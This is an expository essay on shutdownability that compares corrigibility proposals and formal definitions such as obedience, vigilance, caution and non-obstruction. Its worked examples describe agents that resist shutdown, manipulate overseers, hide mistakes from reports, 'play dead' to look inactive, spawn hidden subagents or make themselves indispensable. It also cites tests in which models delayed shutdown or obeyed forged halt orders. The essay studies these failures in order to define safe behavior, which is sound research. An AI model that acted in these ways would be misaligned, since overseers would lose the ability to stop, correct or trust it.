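# Behavioral definitions of shutdownability for AI agents

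## The shutdown problem and why its solution might be defined by behavior

The shutdown problem is to design an AI agent that people can turn off when they want to and that otherwise does its job well. An agent here is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and the problem arises once it is capable enough to interfere with its own off-switch. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) contrasts MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, with more powerful agents. MuZero does not represent the possibility of being shut down and cannot prevent it, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. A more powerful agent might disable its switch, make threats, copy itself to other servers or block access to its power supply, so whether it shuts down would also depend on its own preferences.

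Most researchers who propose a solution assume something about the agent's internals, such as a particular kind of utility function or a particular gap in its preferences, and prove from this that it will leave its shutdown switch alone. A behavioral definition of shutdownability instead refers only to what the agent does, what it would do in other situations, and the consequences of those actions.

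### Why an agent may gain by avoiding shutdown

A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has an incentive to avoid being switched off, because it can't deliver the coffee once it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put this in a line that much of the literature repeats: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The robot doesn't need a survival instinct to have this incentive. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) traces the incentive to the ordinary way of building rational agents, which is to give the agent an objective and have it choose whatever serves that objective best.

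Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, describe this in terms of utility functions. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes, and a standard rational agent picks the action with the highest expected number. For almost any such function, the agent can reach higher values if it keeps running. Soares and colleagues prove that adding a fixed amount of utility for shutting down after someone presses the button can fail to fix this. If the amount is too low, the agent will give up some utility to stop people from pressing the button, and if it is too high, the agent will give up some utility to cause a press, perhaps by doing something alarming enough that the programmers rush to the switch. An amount in between removes both incentives, but that amount changes whenever the agent's prospects change. For example, if the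 agent won the lottery after the amount was set, it would have a new reason to keep running.

Thornley proves related results for a wider class of agents. The agent can leave a button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or try to cause a press, and these options differ only in the probability of a press. Given six conditions, most of them mild (one is that the agent likes better odds of whatever it prefers), an agent that prefers the outcome without a press will reliably try to prevent one, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause one. An agent with no preference either way would avoid this result, but Thornley's example of a fact-discovering agent shows how rarely an agent may lack a preference. This agent can discover from zero to five facts in either a short life or a long one, and within each length it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways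 to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent's preferences are consistent and complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent, it can lack a preference in at most six of the 36.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes that this makes resistance likely. He points out that an agent may have many goals at once, including respect for what people want, and that an urgent request to stop is itself evidence that carrying on would be disastrous. He compares such an agent to a dog that would like to eat something foul but drops it when told to. This is a good objection to confident predictions about any particular agent, but a weaker form of the incentive argument still holds. Agents with a wide range of goals have something to gain by staying on, and designers have no reliable way to check whether a trained agent's other goals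 outweigh that gain.

### What a solution would have to achieve

Soares and colleagues introduced the word "corrigible" for an agent that cooperates with correction, and they gave four informal criteria for it:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break, or at least notifies the programmers.
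4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

Thornley's later statement is narrower and leaves out repairs and successor systems. It describes agents that (1) shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, (2) do not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and (3) otherwise pursue goals competently. Competence is required because a machine that did nothing would otherwise meet the definition, and because, as Thornley notes, developers who had to choose between a shutdownable agent and a useful one might choose the useful one. Thorstad removes the ban on causing the button to be pressed, arguing that encouraging shutdown may not be a flaw in an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe.

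### Three designs and their pictures of the agent

Utility indifference, a technique of Stuart Armstrong's that Soares and colleagues analyze, keeps the reward for shutting down but adjusts it to each action the agent might take. Let U_N be the agent's utility for normal work and U_S a utility that rewards shutting down. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets U_N. If somebody does, it gets U_S + f, where f is the expected value of U_N without a press minus the expected value of U_S with one. Both branches then have the same expected value whatever the agent does, so it will sacrifice no utility to stop people from pressing the button. A serious fault is that it will also sacrifice none to make sure that machinery it builds obeys the button. The agent also has a reason to arrange for the button to be pressed when it gets bad news. For example, an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads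 and nothing if it lands tails expects 5 from merely watching, but 10 if it first builds an arm that presses its own button on tails. The technique uses the classical model of an agent, which assigns a number to every outcome and therefore makes the agent's preferences complete.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences between trajectories of the same length and none between trajectories of different lengths. A trajectory is, roughly, one possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. Thornley defines preference by choice: an agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. Trained this way, the fact-discovering agent would always choose five facts over four in lives of equal length. Between a short life with four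 facts and a long one with five, it would in effect choose at random, and it would still do so if the long life had fifty. Thornley argues that such an agent will not give up anything it values to shift probability between lengths and so will not resist shutdown, even if all it cares about is making paperclips. The theorems on shutdown incentives do not apply to it because, as Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, they all assume complete preferences.

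In the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot allows shutdown because it is uncertain about its objective. It aims to serve a human's utility function but is unsure what that function is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot gives the action a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 6, since a rational human will block the action only when it is bad. The robot leaves the switch working because the human's use of it carries information. *The Veto Variable* (2026) contrasts this with Thornley's design, which would require no uncertainty about the objective. The robot's incentive to keep the switch weakens as it becomes surer of the human's values,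 and can disappear if the human makes mistakes. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that the incentive can disappear even with a perfectly rational human, when each side knows something that the other does not. In their example of a file-deleting assistant, always waiting for approval is worth 1 on average, while running some of the code without asking is worth 1.75.

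These pictures do not all fit one agent. If an agent is exactly indifferent between two options, slightly improving one makes the agent prefer it. Thornley's design needs a lack of preference that survives such an improvement. The agent must prefer an improved option, Y+, to the original, Y, and yet have no preference when it compares either of them with some third option, X. No utility function can represent this, because u(X) = u(Y) and u(X) = u(Y+) rule out u(Y+) > u(Y). A proof that assumes complete preferences and a proof that assumes incomplete preferences cannot both apply to the same agent, so a developer who trained a single agent with both methods could not combine the two proofs.

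But Thornley also remarks that the agents in this proposal have complete preferences in deployment. This seems to be because every option available there could lead to many different lifespans, and the agent fully ranks options that share the same possible lifespans. The gaps in its preferences are between options it would rarely or never face. So two agents whose assumed preferences contradict each other might still behave in much the same way in practice, which is a reason to look for a description of their behavior.

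### Policies, environments and interventions

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, supply the vocabulary for such a description. A policy is the rule that maps an agent's observations to its actions, however the machine implements it. The environment is everything else that determines the outcome, including the human overseer, who may request shutdown. Their running example is a chatbot whose training rewards it for keeping people in conversation. The user may or may not value talking to the chatbot, and the chatbot can shape the conversation. When the user asks it to stop, it may comply or open a new window and continue. H = 0 denotes a request to shut down, and S = 0 denotes that the chatbot shuts down.

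Suppose half of all users like the conversation. Continuing has utility 1 for a user who likes it and −1 for one who does not, and shutdown has utility 0 for everyone. One policy is to converse honestly and stop on request. Users who dislike the conversation ask to stop, so expected utility, the average over outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. Another policy is to charm users so that they never ask to stop, and to open a new window if anyone does anyway. Users who dislike the conversation then never leave, so expected utility is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0.

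A log of the charming chatbot's conversations would show no disobedience, because it would contain no shutdown requests. Finding the fault requires asking what would happen if a request arrived anyway. This is an intervention, written do(H = 0), which sets the request to "shut down" regardless of what normally determines it and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. Under do(H = 0), the charming chatbot shuts down with probability 0. Carey and Everitt define obedience as shutting down with probability 1 under this intervention, as the honest chatbot does. The ordinary conditional probability of shutdown given a request cannot replace the intervention, because it is undefined for a chatbot that never receives a request.

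### What an agent did, would do and is trying to do

What the chatbot did, as recorded in the log, and what it would do, as shown by the intervention, both count as behavior. What an agent is trying to do is a separate question. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives a test for this. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had that action been guaranteed to bring about the outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to light the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so the car's destruction was a side effect. By this test, a coffee robot that resists being switched off in order to finish its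 errand intends to stay on.

Soares's second criterion forbids *attempts* to manipulate, and Thornley's second clause forbids *trying* to prevent or cause a press, so both are at least partly about intention. One chatbot might reduce the number of shutdown requests merely because it is pleasant company, while another might say the same things in order to reduce them. Behavior can help distinguish such cases. Ward and colleagues discuss agents in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally sits at the far end of the level. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of one agent, it still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been its reason for going there. But observed behavior matches intention exactly only if the agent does the best possible thing under every intervention and changes course only for a strict gain, which is again an assumption about its design.

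Carey and Everitt choose a behavioral definition because it is easier to test. The tester does not need access to the agent's internals or assumptions about its design, such as that it maximizes utility. Both advantages matter for deep learning systems, since even their engineers understand little of what goes on inside them. A behavioral definition also applies to agents of all three designs, so proofs that start from different assumptions could reach the same conclusion. Carey and Everitt derive behavioral conclusions for utility indifference and for value uncertainty, each under extra assumptions.

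Soares and colleagues give a reason to hesitate over behavioral definitions. They think it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot, and they compare adding penalties for manipulation to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element. An agent that searches for a way around its shutdown switch and finds none still behaves well for now, so a definition based only on actual conduct would count it as shutdownable. Interventions can expose some of these agents by giving them the opportunity they lacked, but only if someone has thought of the right interventions.

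### Three questions for any behavioral definition

Dropping assumptions about an agent's insides does not remove the need for other knowledge. Carey and Everitt are frank about this. Two of the conditions in their own definition refer to the overseer's true utility function, and anyone who had that function could build an agent to maximize it and would have much less use for a shutdown request. Obedience avoids this trouble but depends on a prior account of what shutting down is. For a simple program that account is easy to give. It is much harder for a system that runs an electricity network, where a sudden stop may be dangerous, or for one that has handed its work to other agents. Three questions therefore help in comparing definitions:

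- **What must one know about the agent?** Ideally its policy is enough, though a policy includes responses to situations that the agent has never met.
- **What must one know about the overseer's values?** A definition that mentions harm or benefit needs some measure of them. One that mentions only whether the agent stopped does not.
- **What must one know about the environment?** Any claim about what would happen under do(H = 0) rests on a causal model of how a request reaches the agent and of what the agent has already set in motion.

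## Obedience: shutting down when told to

Carey and Everitt write obedience as

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

P is a probability under the agent's policy, and the vertical bar means "given". As before, S = 0 means that the system shuts down, and do(H = 0) imposes a shutdown request. The whole line means that the system is certain to shut down when a shutdown request is imposed.

A weaker condition, obedience on distribution, covers only the requests that actually occur:

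P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0

The comma means "and", so the condition is that the probability of a request occurring and the system still running is zero. Every obedient agent meets this condition, but an agent can meet it without being obedient. Suppose an agent runs a warehouse, and its overseer reads a daily report before deciding whether to stop it. The report is accurate on nine days out of ten, and on those days the agent stops if asked. On the tenth day, the agent has made an expensive mistake, which it leaves out of the report, and it would ignore any request to stop until it had covered the loss. The overseer sees nothing wrong and never asks. Every real request therefore leads to a shutdown, and the agent is obedient on distribution. The request arrives on both kinds of day under do(H = 0), so the agent shuts down with probability 0.9.

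How an agent would respond to requests that never come still matters, because which requests come depends on the overseer as well as the agent. If the overseer starts counting the stock by hand, requests will arrive on the bad days and the agent will carry on working. Carey and Everitt prove a general version of this. For any situation in which the agent might disobey, some possible overseer would ask for shutdown in exactly that situation and would lose an arbitrarily large amount if the agent refused. Only full obedience prevents such losses from refusal, though no tester can impose a request in every situation an agent might meet.

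### What counts as shutting down

The formula does not define S = 0. Carey and Everitt stipulate that it covers the AI system and any subagents, and they suggest that an agent that shuts down should ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user. Killing a process may do neither. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how people halt dangerous machinery, Perez (2026) points out that a halted AI agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent. Its work may also be spread across models, tools and cloud services, so a halt at one site can leave the activity running at another.

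An abrupt halt can also be dangerous. In a chemical plant, the running process controls heat, pressure and reactive material, so cutting the power may cause the release that the operators wanted to prevent. Machinery standards therefore distinguish between cutting power immediately (stop category 0) and bringing the machine to a controlled stop before cutting power (category 1). The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to halt "in a safe state", but Perez finds that such provisions are rarely detailed enough to determine what counts as a safe state.

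If S = 0 allows for a controlled stop, the agent must keep acting for a while after the request, and it could pass off further work on its task as part of stopping. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of AI agents at work and found a mild case of this. One model confirmed that a request was genuine, then postponed shutdown because it had finished a software fix but not submitted it. *ShutdownMod* counted this as non-compliance, which seems right for a coding task that anyone could pick up later. But an agent halfway through closing a valve might be right to postpone shutdown. A usable definition has to specify in advance which steps the agent may still take, or how long it has to take them.

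Subagents raise a similar difficulty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) requires any subagents or successors to respect shutdown commands themselves. An agent could meet this requirement by creating a thousand subagents that would each stop if asked, even if nobody knew they existed. Carey and Everitt's stricter version requires one request to the original agent to shut down all of its subagents. It also requires someone to decide which processes count as subagents. A copy of the agent on another server surely does, but another company's agent, hired to do part of the work, may not.

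Nayebi also restates obedience as a requirement that, when the human replies "off", the system must enter, with probability 1, a set of shutdown states it can never leave. But this set includes, by definition, whatever state follows when the agent waits and the human replies "off", so any agent that waits for the reply passes automatically. This is harmless in a model that assumes the switch works. Applied to a real system, the definition would count whatever follows pressing a broken switch as a shutdown, so the description of shutdown has to be independent of the command.

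### Deciding to stop and actually stopping

Carey and Everitt's model has five parts in a chain. The agent makes some early decisions, D₁. The overseer makes a request or doesn't, H. The agent decides how to respond, D₂. The system then shuts down or keeps running, S, and the result affects the overseer's utility, U. The model separates the agent's response from the shutdown because the two can differ. If the agent's early decisions created subagents that refuse to stop, shutdown (S = 0) may be impossible even if the agent now chooses to comply. The request can also bypass the agent's choice, as when someone unplugs a robot.

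Separating D₂ from S makes an agent's obedience depend partly on what it did before the request. As the previous section described, a utility-indifferent agent will give up nothing to ensure that the machinery it builds obeys the button. Such an agent may be willing to stop when asked and still be disobedient, because its machinery keeps running. Less comfortably, the separation also means that a robot that would refuse every request counts as obedient if the overseer can always reach the plug and the robot never interferes with it.

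Perez makes a similar distinction between a language model and the program that runs it. A model that wants to send an email can only request it, and the program holding the email account sends it. That program is ordinary software, and people can halt it by revoking a credential or closing an account, whatever the model writes. Obedience is thus a property of the whole system, and a model's replies are evidence about only part of it. In most of their tests, Biyani and colleagues recorded how a model responded to a request without executing the model's commands, so they observed D₂ but not S.

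### What counts as a request

H needs to be defined as carefully as S. Biyani and colleagues used six wordings, ranging from "Stop now, please" to a notice that doesn't tell the agent to stop, only that the requesting team had cancelled the task. The clarity of the instruction also matters. Thorstad cites an experiment in which three leading models stopped resisting shutdown altogether once the researchers explained how to comply.

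It also matters whether the person giving the order has the authority to do so. Biyani and colleagues also planted emergency halt orders in data files that agents read during their tasks. Stopping was the wrong response, but one model stopped on 26 of the 32 orders. Perez describes an agent that obeyed a stranger who had copied the owner's display name. On the stranger's orders, the agent erased its files, gave up its administrator rights and shut down.

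These agents satisfy obedience as written. It constrains only what happens when a request is genuine, so an agent that stops for everybody satisfies it, as does an agent that never starts work. Thornley's separate demand for competence would exclude an agent that stops for everybody, but only if competence includes ignoring impostors. In their main tests, Biyani and colleagues addressed this problem by identifying a trusted operator through a cryptographic key. The agent could terminate, defer, reject the request, or first ask for a check of its signature. H = 0 can then mean "a signed request from this operator", a definite condition that a tester can impose. Without such a check, a refusal might be disobedience or sensible caution about a forgery.

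Somebody still has to decide who may order a shutdown. Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator, because the danger is visible and stopping is generally safe. In a Californian oil refinery, any employee may recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. Restricting authority can also create danger, and Perez imagines a connected oven overheating when the only person at home is a child with no account. With AI agents, the developer, the deployer and the company that runs the servers can often each stop part of the system, but none of them can stop all of it. The formula has a single overseer, but that role may then be split among several people who disagree.

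### When the agent must comply

Even a clear request from the right person might come at a bad moment. Thorstad therefore defines the shutdown problem relative to a set of circumstances, C. The task is to design agents that:

1. shut down on request in circumstances C;
2. do not try to prevent shutdown requests in those circumstances;
3. otherwise pursue their goals competently.

Thorstad refers to a request instead of a button because a button is only one way to make a request. He also drops Thornley's ban on causing requests. An agent that discovers a disastrous flaw in its own plan and urges its overseer to stop it would break Thornley's rule but not Thorstad's. Without the ban, only the demand for competence would count against a less helpful agent that builds an arm to press its own button whenever it gets bad news.

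Much depends on the choice of C. Thorstad examines arguments that AI poses an existential risk, so he takes C to be the circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. That suits his purpose but makes a poor general standard, because an agent could ignore every shutdown request during routine work and still pass. It is also hard to apply. Overseers often want to stop an agent because they can't tell how bad the consequences of continuing would be. If the agent judges whether C holds, an agent that wrongly believes its plan is harmless will conclude that it may refuse. A safer choice would define C by facts the overseer can check, for example by including every situation except a few listed operations that are dangerous to interrupt. Carey and Everitt's definition of obedience has no such limit, though they accept that designers may have to restrict users'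 control when users make harmful requests.

### Shutting down eventually

Another way to weaken obedience is to drop the request and ask only whether the agent eventually shuts down. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, do this to study whether an agent that shuts down in testing will still do so in a slightly different setting. They model the world as a Markov decision process, in which the agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards along the way. Some states are "safe", and once the agent enters one, it can move only to other safe states. The modeler decides which states count as safe, and could include only those in which the agent has shut down without creating remote subagents.

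A policy is "bounded time safe" if, from any starting state, it reaches a safe state with probability 1 after a finite number of steps. In the quantitative version, an environment together with its rewards is (N, ε)-safe if every policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best possible reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average.

Under their stability theorem, if an environment is (N, ε)-safe, then any sufficiently similar environment is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe, provided that its safe states are clearly distinct from its other states. Two environments are similar if their states can be matched so that the same actions bring similar rewards and lead to similar states. For instance, if every policy within 0.1 of the best stops within 20 steps on average, then in a similar enough environment every policy within 0.05 of the best stops within 21 steps on average.

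The proviso about distinct safe states is essential. Gunter and colleagues construct a "playing dead" state that is almost identical to shutdown, except that at each step the agent can take an action with a small chance of escape. If that chance is one in a thousand, the agent stays inactive for a thousand steps on average and then resumes its work. Replacing true shutdown with this state changes the environment by an arbitrarily small amount, yet afterwards no nearly optimal policy ever reaches a safe state. An overseer who checked for shutdown by looking for inactivity could easily mistake playing dead for shutdown.

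This first theorem assumes that the agent nearly maximizes a known reward, so it isn't model-agnostic. A second theorem covers a fixed policy, such as a trained language model, without any assumption about rewards. It also replaces certainty with a probability of reaching a safe state. Language models typically give every possible output at least a tiny probability, so a demand for certainty would class practically all of them as unsafe. (Obedience has the same trouble whenever shutdown depends on a model's output.) The theorem limits how fast the probability of eventual shutdown can fall as the environment changes. With a single safe state, the limit per unit of change is

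1/(1 − λ) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ))

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher the longer the policy tends to linger before shutting down. At λ = 0.9 the limit is 110, and at λ = 0.99 it is 10,100, so the guarantee is much weaker for slow agents. It holds only for small changes, and Gunter and colleagues concede that these may be too small to matter in practice. They also expect more capable models to become better at telling testing from deployment, which makes the two settings less similar in the sense that the theorem needs.

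Eventual shutdown is far weaker than obedience in one respect, because it permits temporary resistance. An agent could ignore its overseer for months, do serious damage, and still reach a safe state in finite time. As an extreme example, Gunter and colleagues note that if any environment is given a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown at every step, the average time to shutdown becomes at most a million steps, whatever the agent does. They agree that this would not make anyone safe. The modeler can tighten the definition by counting only states reached within some time limit as safe, but to get close to obedience, the limit would have to run from the overseer's request. Eventual shutdown is stricter in another respect, since an obedient agent may run forever if nobody asks it to stop.

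### How the request came about

A larger problem, which better definitions of "shutdown" and "request" will not fix, is that obedience doesn't depend on why the overseer made a request or failed to make one. Carey and Everitt give an example in which an operator wants the agent to shut down half the time. Without manipulation, the operator asks for shutdown exactly when they want it, but a manipulated operator may fail to ask. A utility-indifferent agent in this example manipulates the operator and then follows their instructions. It is obedient, but the operator's expected utility is −¼, below the neutral level of zero. Nayebi proves more generally that an agent can obey shutdown commands and leave the human worse off on average, or benefit the human while disobeying them.

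The gap comes from the same feature that makes obedience so strict. The intervention do(H = 0) replaces whatever normally determines the request, so anything the agent did to influence the request has no effect on whether it counts as obedient. Suppose the charming chatbot from the previous section no longer opened new windows but kept its charm. It would be fully obedient, because it would stop at once if anyone asked, but the half of its users who dislike the conversation would still never leave.

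## Shutdown instructability: conditions on the overseer and on the harm of shutdown

An obedient chatbot can still charm its users into never asking it to stop. Carey and Everitt therefore add two conditions. Vigilance concerns when the overseer requests shutdown, and caution concerns what the overseer would lose if the agent shut down. They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious.

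### Vigilance

An overseer is vigilant if they request shutdown whenever they need to. Let I be the information that the overseer has when deciding. Then vigilance means

if E[U | I] < E[U_{S=0} | I], then H = 0

E[U | I] is the overseer's expected utility given the information I and the agent's actual policy. E[U_{S=0} | I] is their expected utility given the same information if the system shut down. A vigilant overseer asks for shutdown whenever it would be better. An agent ensures vigilance if, under its policy, the probability that the overseer fails to ask when they should is zero.

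The charming chatbot fails to ensure vigilance, because the users who dislike the conversation don't ask the chatbot to stop, even though they know they would be better off if it did.

The vigilance condition allows unnecessary requests. An overseer who always requests shutdown is vigilant with any agent, but an obedient agent will then do no work. Carey and Everitt point out that an overseer who knows more about what the agent will do can stay vigilant with fewer requests.

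Vigilance is weaker than it sounds because it depends on what the overseer can observe. Suppose the charm instead stops users from noticing whether the conversation is good for them. All users then have the same information, and on that information the conversation is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, the same as shutdown. Users who never ask for shutdown therefore count as vigilant, and the chatbot passes because it has left them with too little information to object.

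But mistaken beliefs about the agent don't excuse an overseer. The expectation depends on the agent's actual policy, including what it will do later, whether or not the overseer knows that policy. For example, an agent might send a report headed "all clear" only when it is about to delete customer records. An overseer who trusts the report and leaves the agent running has made an understandable mistake, but they aren't vigilant, because shutdown would be better given that report and that policy. The agent has therefore failed to ensure that the overseer is vigilant.

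### Caution

An agent can be obedient and ensure vigilance but still do harm, by making its own shutdown too harmful. Suppose an agent takes over a hospital's medication records and deletes the old system. It keeps the records badly, which is worth −3 to the overseer, but shutting it down would leave the wards with no records, which is worth −10. The agent would shut down if asked, but the overseer, who understands the situation perfectly, sensibly doesn't ask because shutdown would be worse.

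Caution rules this out:

E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0

This condition requires that, if the agent shut down after its earlier actions, the overseer's expected utility would be at least zero, which Carey and Everitt set as the neutral level. The hospital agent fails the condition because shutting it down has an expected utility of −10.

The choice of neutral level affects caution but not vigilance. Vigilance compares two outcomes, so moving the zero point makes no difference to it. Caution compares one outcome with zero, so the same agent fails if zero stands for a hospital with its old records system but passes if zero stands for a hospital with no records.

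The formula is also weaker than the usual descriptions of it, because it only requires that shutdown not be harmful on average across all situations. Carey and Everitt say that a cautious agent can "always" be shut down without disutility, and Gunter and colleagues summarize the condition as shutdown never being harmful. But if shutting an agent down is worth 1 on nine days out of ten and −8 on the tenth, the average is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, so the agent counts as cautious. A developer who wants shutdown to be harmless every time would have to impose the condition separately in each situation.

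Carey and Everitt also define a weak form of shutdown instructability. It keeps vigilance and caution but replaces obedience with obedience on distribution, which covers only the requests that actually occur.

### Four chatbots

In Carey and Everitt's formal model, the chatbot first chooses whether to respect or manipulate the user, and then whether to obey the user's request or do the opposite. The user either likes the conversation (L = 1) or doesn't (L = 0), each with probability ½. Users whom the chatbot respects ask for what they want. Manipulation reverses the request, so users who like the conversation ask to stop and users who dislike it ask to continue. As before, the utility is 1 or −1 if the chatbot keeps running and 0 if it shuts down.

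Carey and Everitt discuss the policies that respect and obey, and that manipulate and invert. The same equations settle the other two combinations.

| Policy | The chatbot keeps running for | Expected utility | Obedient? | Ensures vigilance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | users who like it | ½ | yes | yes |
| Manipulate and obey | users who dislike it | −½ | yes | no |
| Respect and invert | users who dislike it | −½ | no | yes |
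| Manipulate and invert | users who like it | ½ | no | yes |

All four are cautious, since shutdown costs nobody anything. Only the chatbot that respects and obeys is shutdown instructable.

The chatbot that manipulates and inverts tricks a user who dislikes the conversation into asking it to continue, then shuts down. It tricks a user who likes the conversation into asking it to stop, then continues. Every user gets the same result as under the honest policy, so expected utility is again ½. But under do(H = 0) this chatbot is certain to keep running, so it isn't obedient. It also fails the weak form of obedience, because half of its users ask it to stop and it ignores them.

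This chatbot ensures vigilance because users need to ask for shutdown only if they would otherwise do worse under the chatbot's actual policy than under shutdown. The chatbot shuts down for everyone who dislikes it, so nobody needs to ask. Checking for vigilance therefore reveals manipulation only when someone fails to ask for a shutdown that would have left them better off.

### Why a shutdown instructable agent is beneficial

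Carey and Everitt call a policy beneficial if the overseer's expected utility is at least zero, and they prove that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial. The proof goes as follows:

1. Sort everything the overseer might observe into two groups. Group A contains the observations on which expected utility is lower than it would be under shutdown. Group B contains the rest.
2. In group A, vigilance means that the overseer asks for shutdown, and obedience means that the system shuts down. Expected utility is then the same as under shutdown. (Strictly, this shows that group A is empty, since an outcome can't be both equal to shutdown and worse than it.)
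3. In group B, expected utility is at least as high as under shutdown, because of how the observations were sorted.
4. Averaging over both groups gives E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}].
5. Caution says that E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0, so E[U] ≥ 0.

Suppose an overseer watches a warning light on a machine that an agent controls. Letting the agent run has utility 4 when the light is green, −2 when amber and −30 when red. Shutting the agent down has utility 1, 0 and −5, respectively. The light is green 70 percent of the time, amber 20 percent and red 10 percent. Always shutting down would have expected utility 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.2, so the agent is cautious. If the overseer asks for shutdown on amber and red and the agent obeys, expected utility is 0.7 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × (−5) = 2.3. If the overseer responds to amber but misses every red light, expected utility falls to 0.7 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × (−30)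 = −0.2, and the guarantee no longer holds.

The guarantee is only that the overseer will not end up below neutral on average. Outcomes on particular days can still be bad, such as the −5 on red. An agent that is cautious and always shuts down immediately also meets this guarantee.

The proof also doesn't require full obedience. In step 2, the overseer has actually requested shutdown, so the agent only needs to obey requests that occur. Weakly shutdown instructable agents are therefore beneficial too, and requiring full obedience needs a separate argument.

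### Shutdown alignment

Shutdown alignment is another way to protect the overseer, and it doesn't depend on a shutdown request. An agent is shutdown aligned if it shuts down with probability 1 whenever, given the overseer's information, not shutting down would have lower expected utility than shutting down. Carey and Everitt consider this definition because shutdown instructability requires constant supervision, which may be impractical. A shutdown aligned agent could instead infer what its overseer wants from past interactions and shut down without being told.

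The same proof shows that a cautious, shutdown aligned agent is beneficial, except that step 2 now follows directly from the definition. Every shutdown instructable agent is also shutdown aligned, but the reverse is false. The chatbot that manipulates and inverts is a counterexample, since it shuts down for exactly the users who need it to but ignores what they say, so it isn't obedient. An agent that is shutdown aligned, cautious and obedient is shutdown instructable, because its overseer never needs to ask for shutdown and so can't fail to ask when they should.

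The difference between the two kinds of agent may be small in practice. Carey and Everitt argue that if an agent is unsure what its overseer wants and doesn't always shut down, its only way to achieve shutdown alignment may be to let the overseer give an accurate instruction and then follow it. The inverting chatbot doesn't need an accurate instruction because it can infer the user's wishes from the reversed request.

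### Non-obstruction: what happens if the overseer changes their mind

Carey and Everitt give a reason to prefer the chatbot that obeys, even if both chatbots leave users equally well off. They take it from the researcher Alexander Turner, who suggested that people want correctable systems because what they want might change. Turner calls the property non-obstruction.

Carey and Everitt say that a policy weakly outperforms shutdown if E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}]. They then consider changes to the overseer's values, together with any changes in when the overseer asks for shutdown. For instance, someone who disliked the chatbot might start to enjoy it and stop asking it to go away. A policy is non-obstructive with respect to a set of such changes if it weakly outperforms shutdown under all of them.

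No agent could be expected to cope with every possible change, since a change might make the overseer stop paying attention. Carey and Everitt therefore limit the claim to changes that preserve vigilance, meaning that the overseer stays vigilant wherever they were vigilant before. They prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under all vigilance-preserving changes.

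One direction follows from the proof of benefit. An obedient agent stays obedient when the overseer's values or habits change, because do(H = 0) overrides whatever normally leads to a request. Vigilance is assumed to hold after the change. Steps 1 to 4 of the proof therefore apply to the changed overseer, so the policy does at least as well as shutdown.

For the other direction, Carey and Everitt take an agent that lacks one of the two properties and construct an overseer whom it would harm. If the agent isn't obedient, they use the overseer described earlier, who asks for shutdown in exactly the situation where the agent refuses. If the agent doesn't ensure vigilance, the overseer sometimes fails to ask for shutdown when they should. Carey and Everitt then replace this overseer with one who sees the same things and makes the same requests, but for whom each of those lapses is ruinous. The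 new overseer is vigilant in the same situations as the original, but the agent leaves them far worse off than shutdown would.

The chatbot that manipulates users and inverts their requests fails this test. Suppose its users stop caring about the conversation and just want it to do as they say. The chatbot still continues when they ask it to stop, and stops when they ask it to continue. They would be better off if it shut down. An honest, obedient chatbot would serve them without being changed.

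The theorem supplies the missing argument for full obedience. The proof of benefit covers one overseer with one set of values. The theorem's comparison with shutdown also holds if the designers got those values wrong or the values change later, even if the agent doesn't notice the change.

But the theorem doesn't cover caution. The overseer loses 3 with the hospital agent running and would lose 10 if it were shut down, so running the agent is better than shutting it down. Non-obstruction therefore permits an agent to make itself indispensable, and the definition still needs caution as a separate condition.

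The restriction to vigilance-preserving changes also leaves out an important case. Suppose a user enjoys the chatbot and so has no need to ask it to stop. Over a year the conversations become bad for them, but by then talking to it is a habit and they never think of asking. They were vigilant before the change but not after it, so the theorem does not apply.

### The manipulation that remains

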